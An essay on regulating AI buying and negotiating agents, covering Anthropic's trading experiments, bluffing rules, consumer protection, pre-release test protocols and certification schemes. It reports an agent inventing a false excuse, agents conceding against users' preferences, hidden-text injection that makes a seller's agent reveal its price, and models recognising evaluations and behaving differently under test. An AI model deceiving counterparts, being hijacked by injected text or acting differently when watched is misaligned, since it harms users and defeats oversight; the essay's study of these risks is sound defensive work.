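Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each person's agent received $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

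Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the average price was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

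Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. In the MIT-led competition, by contrast, instructions mattered a great deal, but the entrants had tested and refined theirs, while the employees were each interviewed for less than ten minutes.

A later trial suggests that what agents know about their users matters too. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each person. Across pairs of books, the agent's preference matched its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users, not because they traded badly. As in the earlier trial, the agent's model made more difference than its instructions.

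### Whether the user would notice

In Project Deal, people rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is limited evidence that users can't tell. People carried out deals only from the market where everyone had Opus, so nobody received anything Haiku bought. Participants were judging lists of hypothetical trades, and there were only 28 of them.

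But there is good reason to expect the same result elsewhere. If an agent buys the $120-to-$150 shoes for $147, its user may be pleased to see a price $3 below the limit, since the receipt doesn't show that the seller would have taken $120.

The user wouldn't learn much from experience either. Suppose a weaker agent costs its user an extra $2.45 per purchase, as Haiku did, and prices for similar goods typically vary by about $10 for other reasons. The user would need roughly 260 purchases with each agent to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

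A rule that relies on user complaints will therefore miss most bad bargaining. Asking the user to confirm each deal won't help much, because the confirmation screen shows the same price as the receipt. The provider can detect bad bargaining more easily because it can compare thousands of negotiations.

### What an agent may hide or bluff about

Human negotiators can generally keep their limits secret but may not lie about facts. A false claim about one's own limit falls between the two. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but according to a comment on the rules, a statement about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily isn't one. An invented rival offer is different, and in *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly made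 up a higher offer from someone else.

The table applies this distinction to a buyer's agent with a $150 limit.

| What the agent sends to the seller | What kind of conduct it is | How the law generally treats a human who does this |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd rather not discuss my budget" | Concealment | Lawful |
| "$130 is the most I can pay" | A bluff about its own limit | Usually tolerated |
| "Another shop has them for $115", when none does | A false statement of fact | Possible grounds for a claim or for undoing the deal |
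| Hidden text that makes the seller's agent reveal its lowest price | Interference with the other side's agent | No close equivalent |

Agents can also misstate facts without anyone wanting them to. During Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human instead of acting as an agent. The false excuse did no harm. But an agent that invented a medical bill to get a lower price could expose its user to a legal claim over a lie the user never saw, because contract law generally treats the agent's acts as the user's own.

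The best argument for letting agents bluff is that honesty can reveal a limit. If an agent says "no" when asked whether it would pay $160 but declines to answer about $150, the seller can guess that it would pay $150. A provider can solve this by having the agent refuse all questions about its limit. Users would then lose little from a ban on false statements, except whatever a convincing bluff might have won them.

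Bluffing is also more acceptable between people who expect it, but some agents are easily deceived. In Project Vend, an employee convinced the shop's agent, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the name he preferred for its manager. If bluffing were allowed, users whose agents bluff well would gain largely at the expense of people whose agents are gullible.

Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without mistreating the other side. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), another summary of the same story, reports that the company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. That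 document would resemble a signed mandate, with rules of conduct alongside the spending limit.

Fairness to the other side can conflict with loyalty to the user. In the book trial, as 凤凰网 describes it, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Colleagues might well approve of that, but a buyer paying for an agent probably wouldn't. Under a duty of loyalty, the agent would need the user's permission to make such a concession.

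### Unequal agents: ordinary competition or a consumer problem?

People already pay for better lawyers and estate agents, and consumer law doesn't try to make everyone's representative equally good. On this view, a weak agent is just a cheaper product. It may still get a better price than a user who hates haggling and would have paid full price. If a stronger agent costs $20 a month more and saves $2.45 per purchase, a user must make at least nine purchases a month to save money overall, so many people would sensibly choose the weaker one. Competition also tends to make models cheap once they are no longer the best, whereas a legal minimum standard could keep free agents off the market.

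One reason to treat it as a consumer-protection problem is that users can't see the quality they are paying for. Providers have little reason to improve something their customers don't notice, and may compete on speed and friendliness instead. The losses may also fall mainly on people who rely on free or small models, while large shops can afford the best ones.

Users also can't always fix the problem by buying a better agent. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, switching the buyer's agent from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1 raised the average discount from 3.0% to 6.1%. When the buyer used DeepSeek-R1, the same switch on the seller's side cut the average discount from 17.4% to 6.1%.

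The seller may also control the information that an agent needs. Kern (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* that a car dealer can decide which prices to disclose and through which channels, so a buyer may stay at a disadvantage even with a very capable agent. Her article features the head of CarEdge, which sells automated negotiation to car buyers and would benefit if dealers had to work with its software.

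The competition argument is persuasive for modest price differences between agents that follow their instructions. It is much weaker for an agent that reveals its user's limit or spends more than the user allowed, because no one would knowingly accept those defects to save on a subscription. It also fails if a provider quietly moves its users to a cheaper model while advertising the same service. Even for modest differences, competition can work only if people can find out how well an agent bargains before they choose it, and they can't judge that from the price it got them on an earlier purchase.

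## How tests before release could support binding standards

People could judge an agent before choosing it if someone independent had measured how it shops and bargains. A pre-deployment test is a controlled trial of an agent before it handles real users' money. Researchers have already built the mock shops and simulated negotiations needed for such tests, but providers don't have to act on the findings. Turning a finding into a binding standard takes several more decisions, and experiments can settle only some of them.

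### From an experiment to a rule

To test for overspending, for example, someone must first define the harm as the user paying more than the limit they set. The measure is then the share of purchases in which the full charge, including tax, delivery and any renewals, exceeds that limit. If the measure did not specify the full charge, a provider could count a $149 pair of shoes with $15 delivery as within a $150 limit.

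Next, a standards body specifies the kinds of shop, the users' instructions and the number of runs in the test, so that two laboratories testing the same agent get similar results. It also has to define what is being tested, which should be the finished product and not just the model.

An experiment can show that an agent overspends once in 1,000 purchases, but whoever sets the standard has to judge whether that rate is acceptable. If the average overspend is $39, these errors cost users about 4 cents per purchase on average. If the agent instead books a wrong, non-refundable $2,000 holiday once in 1,000 bookings, the average cost is $2 per booking. A standard could reasonably be stricter about purchases that nobody can undo.

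A legislature, regulator or card network then decides who runs the test and what effect a pass has. A pass could be a condition of doing business or a partial defence against fines, or the score could simply be published. The rule must also specify when the provider has to test again.

### A sample protocol

The table sets out a possible protocol for agents that buy and negotiate. The numbers are illustrative.

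| Subject | Set-up | What counts as a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | 3,000 different purchases and negotiations, some with monthly budgets | The full charge exceeds the limit | Failure rate below 0.1% |
| Confirmation | 3,000 deals across all autonomy settings | The agent skips a required confirmation, or the screen misstates the price, seller or return terms | Failure rate below 0.1% |
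| Conflicts of interest | 2,000 pairs of identical tasks, with a commission added to one task in each pair | The agent hides the commission or favours the seller that pays it | No hidden commission; net shift towards paying sellers below 1% |
| Manipulation | Testers spend 200 hours attacking the agent with hidden instructions, false claims and deceptive pages | The agent overpays, pays the wrong seller or reveals the user's limit | No attack that works repeatedly |
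| Logs | Testers compare the agent's logs with the mock shop's and mock bank's own records | An entry is missing or false | Failure rate below 0.1% |
| Cancellation | Users withdraw permission at 3,000 random moments, some during checkout | A payment starts more than 10 seconds later | Failure rate below 0.1% |

An agent that never bought anything would pass most of these tests, so the protocol also needs a minimum success rate on ordinary tasks, perhaps 90%. Testers should run the spending tasks both with and without a cap on the payment token. A cap can hide the fact that a model ignores spending limits until the model overspends at a shop where the cap doesn't work.

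The conflict test uses many pairs of runs because an agent's choices vary from run to run, so one changed choice is weak evidence of bias. Suppose that in 100 of the 2,000 pairs, the agent picks the paying seller in only one of the two runs. If the commission has no effect, about 50 of those picks should come from the run with the commission. If 70 came from that run and 30 from the other, that would be strong evidence of bias. The net shift would be 40 purchases in 2,000, or 2%, and the agent would fail.

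In the negotiation tasks, the testers can calculate the agent's share of the surplus. If the seller would accept $120 for the shoes and the buyer would pay up to $150, an agent that buys them for $132 gets $18 of the $30 surplus, or 60%. No particular share is the right one, so publishing this score makes more sense than setting a pass mark. But paying above the buyer's limit or inventing a rival offer should count as a failure.

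### How many runs a threshold needs

Suppose an agent fails in a proportion p of purchases. Its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, the tester sets this chance at 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is 1% after 300 clean runs, 0.1% after 3,000, and 0.01% after 30,000.

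Even a bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 wrong purchases in a million. A provider that handles 10 million purchases a month could pass the test and make 10,000 mistakes every month.

A test that requires a perfect score also fails many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a few failures lets more good agents pass without making it easier for bad ones. The table shows an agent's chance of passing tests of three lengths, each designed to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

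| Runs | Failures allowed | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.05% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | Over 99% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 4% | 92% | Over 99% |

These figures hold only if the provider takes the test once. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the shortest test, but a 64% chance of passing at least once if its provider can take the test 20 times and report only the best result. Testers should therefore register each attempt before it starts and publish how many the provider needed.

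### Why repeating a task adds little

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeats of similar tasks aren't. Suppose a tester reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 30 shopping tasks 100 times each. If the agent misreads prices that exclude tax, it will probably do so in nearly every repeat of a task with such a price. If none of the 30 tasks includes such a price, none of the 3,000 runs will reveal the problem.

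Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per task, and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same result). With 100 repeats per task and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent runs, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. With a ρ of 0.5, they give about as much as 59, and the bound is 5%. A test with no failures gives no information about ρ, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate ρ from earlier experiments or, better, use 3,000 different tasks that vary the shop, page layout, product, currency and wording.

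Random runs can't establish an agent's failure rate under deliberate attack, however many are done, because a dishonest seller who finds one hidden instruction that works will use it on every agent that visits. The protocol therefore gives human attackers a fixed amount of time and lets them adapt their attacks. A pass means that skilled people failed to find a reliable attack in 200 hours, though someone with 2,000 hours might still find one.

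### Who should run the test

A provider that chooses and pays its own tester gives the tester a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant hired its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

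Current US proposals only partly reflect this lesson. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, the FTC could not recognise a certifier that was owned or controlled by a single agent provider or large platform, or that earned most of its revenue from one. But a certifier could still earn a fifth of its income from each of five providers, and each could threaten to switch to a more lenient certifier. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House proposal for the largest AI developers, has a similar weakness. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a federal centre would license independent verification organisations and each developer would have to retain one. AI companies have suggested a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees US stockbrokers, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

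Under all three plans, the FTC could follow Gujarat's example by assigning certifiers at random, setting their fees and retesting a sample of the agents they passed.

### Where a test could enter the law

Six existing or proposed schemes could give a test some legal or commercial force.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover buying agents? | What a pass or participation brings |
|---|---|---|---|
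| AI AGENT Act certification | Proposed | Yes | A presumption of compliance |
| EU harmonised standards under the AI Act | Law in force, but high-risk duties not yet applicable | Rarely | A presumption of compliance |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Law in force | Yes, if an authority admits them | A report for regulators and some protection from fines |
| UK live testing | Running | Some payment agents | Supervised experience |
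| Card-network admission | Private rules in use | Yes, when they pay by card | Access to the network |
| Secure AI Development Act | Proposed | Only if the underlying model is dangerous enough | Security guidance |

The AI AGENT Act is the closest fit. Certification would create a presumption of compliance, meaning that an agent would be treated as having met its duties to users unless someone proved otherwise. If a certified agent paid $189 despite a $150 limit, the FTC would have to produce enough evidence to overcome that presumption. The certifier would have to publish standards at least as strict as those duties and reassess agents periodically.

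But the June draft doesn't require a test before release. Providers could register by declaring that they comply, and the FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft appears to let an agent start work in the meantime. The presumption is also broader than any test could justify, since it covers all the agent's duties, from data protection to loyalty. Congress could fix both problems by requiring a test before release and limiting the presumption to whatever the certifier had tested.

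Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard (one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. Most shopping agents aren't high-risk, so this presumption wouldn't apply to them. The simplest way to extend it would be for the proposed Digital Fairness Act to refer to a harmonised standard for confirmation screens and conflict disclosures. The proposal already includes one way to turn evidence into rules quickly, because the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the Commission could add to the list of banned deceptive designs without new legislation. That power covers designs that deceive people, so it would need extending to cover those that deceive only agents.

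In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act's sandboxes are open to innovative AI systems generally, so a shopping agent could take part. At the end, the regulator writes a report that the provider can use as evidence of compliance. A provider that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox, or under consumer law if the consumer authority took part in the supervision. The provider must still compensate anyone it harms.

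The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, goes further by testing products on real customers. Its AI Live Testing scheme uses a controlled live-market setting, Retail Banker International (2026) reports. The scheme's second group has eight firms, including Barclays and the payments company GoCardless, and the uses they are testing include agentic payments (FCA (2026)). Testing began in April and should finish by the end of the year, with an evaluation due in early 2027.

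Regulators can learn from the scheme what goes wrong, but it includes too few firms to certify a market. The FCA doesn't describe any certificate or presumption at the end of it, and has said it will rely on existing frameworks to avoid extra AI regulations. It is nonetheless preparing a framework for agentic finance that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In its November guidance, the FCA warns that some agents may need authorisation. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A firm might have to show test results to get authorisation. The FCA might not regulate an agent that only chose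 shoes and left the payment to a bank's app.

Card networks could act fastest, because they already decide which agents can use their systems and would only have to change a contract. American Express, for example, requires agents to be registered before it will cover their errors. A network could require a test report at registration. That rule would not apply to agents that pay by bank transfer or stablecoin, and a network might care more about fraud, which costs its banks money, than about whether the user got a good deal.

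### The Secure AI Development Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced a second bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), on the same day as the AI AGENT Act. It would require providers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain advanced models at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would work out how to identify these models.

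*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a summary from Warner's office, calls this a "mandatory pre-deployment testing process", but the provider would only have to give access to the model. Failing to do so could cost at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding point out that the provider wouldn't need approval to release the model, wouldn't have to fix anything the tests found, and could apparently release it even if the NSA hadn't finished testing.

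The bill would cover a shopping agent only if it covered the model the agent runs on. GPT-6 Astra might be covered because it can find software vulnerabilities, but the NSA would then test for those abilities, not for a habit of picking the first search result. Extending the bill to commercial agents would mean adding consumer harm to the definition and giving the work to a different agency, since the NSA has no particular expertise in consumer purchases. The deadline is the more useful idea to borrow. Three weeks would be ample for the automated part of a shopping test, since 50 copies of the agent could finish 3,000 five-minute runs in five hours.

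None of the US bills is likely to pass soon. King & Spalding considered passage in the current Congress unlikely.

### What happened with payment-card security

The main card networks have required security certification since 2004, when they introduced the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which they enforce through their contracts. Large shops need a yearly assessment, while small ones usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

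The record is mixed. Assessors certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, and about two months later attackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards used by its customers. Verizon, which assesses companies under the standard, found in its *2020 Payment Security Report* that 27.9% of organisations had stayed fully compliant between yearly assessments, down from 55.4% three years earlier.

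Defenders of the standard argue that it works when companies follow it. They cite another Verizon finding, that none of the breached companies it investigated over ten years had been fully compliant at the time of the breach. But if most companies are out of compliance at any given moment, most breached companies will be too, even if the rules do nothing to prevent breaches. Investigators also look much harder for lapses after a theft than assessors do on a routine visit.

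Washington State gave these certificates legal effect in 2010. A large business that fails to protect card data can owe banks the cost of replacing the cards, but not if it passed an assessment within the year before the breach. Nobody can later revoke the assessment for this purpose. The rule rewards companies for getting assessed, but it also protects a company that stopped following the standard a week after its assessment.

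Chip cards did better. The chip checked every payment, rather than one day's practices each year. In October 2015, US card networks also began charging the cost of counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side, the shop's or the bank's, had not adopted chips. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded. Some criminals moved to online fraud, so total losses didn't fall nearly as much.

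For shopping agents, this favours standards that require a control, such as ordinary software that blocks any payment above the user's limit. A tester can confirm that the control works, and it will then operate on every purchase. Standards for qualities that no simple control can guarantee, such as loyalty and bargaining skill, rely more on repeated testing.

### Objections

Agents may behave better when they know they are being tested. Volkswagen designed cars to do this, with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might do something similar without anyone planning it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.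 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent at work.

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. A certifier's best response is to run some of the tests in real shops, with real money and ordinary user accounts, and compare the results with those from the mock shop. If the agent overspends ten times as often in real shops, the mock results are not a reliable guide to its behaviour after release. The comparison can't detect every difference, because rare failures show up only over thousands of purchases. This limit is another reason to prefer spending controls that work however the model behaves.

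Providers may also train their agents to pass the tests. When US insurers introduced a crash test of the driver's-side front corner in 2012, manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. The institute then began rating the passenger side too.

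Training an agent to pass a test can benefit users, for example by teaching it to add up every checkout total. It's a problem if the agent instead learns the particular shops used in the test. To guard against this, a certifier can publish the rules and some sample tasks, keep the actual tasks secret, and replace them regularly. A provider can't easily challenge a result it can't examine, so the certifier should release tasks once it has retired them.

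Approval can go out of date quickly because models and shops change. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed which row of products it preferred. A certificate should therefore name the version tested and expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months. Requiring the full protocol after every small change would delay security fixes, so a provider could instead run a short check of 300 new tasks after each update. This check would almost certainly detect a rise in the failure rate to 2%, but would miss a rise to 0.5% about one time in five. A new model, a new commission deal or a rewrite of the payment software should trigger the full protocol.

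Certification also costs small companies more per purchase. If it costs $100,000, a provider with a million purchases pays 10 cents for each, and one with 10,000 pays $10. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC. A public set of mock shops would reduce the cost for everyone, and fees could depend on revenue. The law could also exempt people who run their own agents and let small providers start with a low spending cap and a shorter test. Large companies would still have some advantage, which lawmakers have to weigh against the harm that a careless start-up can do to its users.

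An agent can pass a test before release and still make 1,000 wrong purchases in a million, so its certificate is very weak evidence of whether a particular purchase was correct. The signed mandate and the logs are much better evidence. A provider could still use the certificate to shift blame to the user, by arguing that the agent passed and the user's instruction must therefore have been unclear. A legislature that creates a presumption of compliance for certified agents should limit it to regulators' penalties and state that it doesn't apply when a user claims a refund or compensation.

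Certificates can also mislead users by attracting untrustworthy providers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. A compulsory test avoids this problem because all providers have to take it, but a voluntary test needs to be hard enough that bad agents fail.

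### Monitoring after release

After release, an agent soon makes more purchases than any test included. Suppose a provider handles a million purchases a month, 1 in 1,000 goes wrong, and a tenth of the affected users complain. The provider should receive about 100 complaints a month, and chance alone will usually move that figure by about 10. A month with 140 complaints probably means something has changed. A rule could require the provider to report such a jump, pause the feature responsible and retest.

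Users can't see some mistakes, such as a skipped offer or a poorly negotiated price. To find them, a regulator can use mystery shoppers, and a provider can search again for better offers on a random sample of completed purchases. Someone other than the provider should also analyse the results, since the provider may be earning commissions from the mistakes.

Some problems will be visible only when records from several companies are combined. If a shop's hidden text affects three providers' agents, each provider may see only a few odd purchases. The Secure AI Development Act would have NIST collect voluntary reports of AI incidents and link those that concern the same event. Warner's office modelled the system on aviation safety reporting, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The bill's definition of a safety incident includes events that put property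 at greater risk, which might cover users' money. But providers have little reason to volunteer reports if they could lose a certificate as a result. Regulators could make reporting compulsory for certified agents and set heavier penalties for hiding a failure than for the failure itself.
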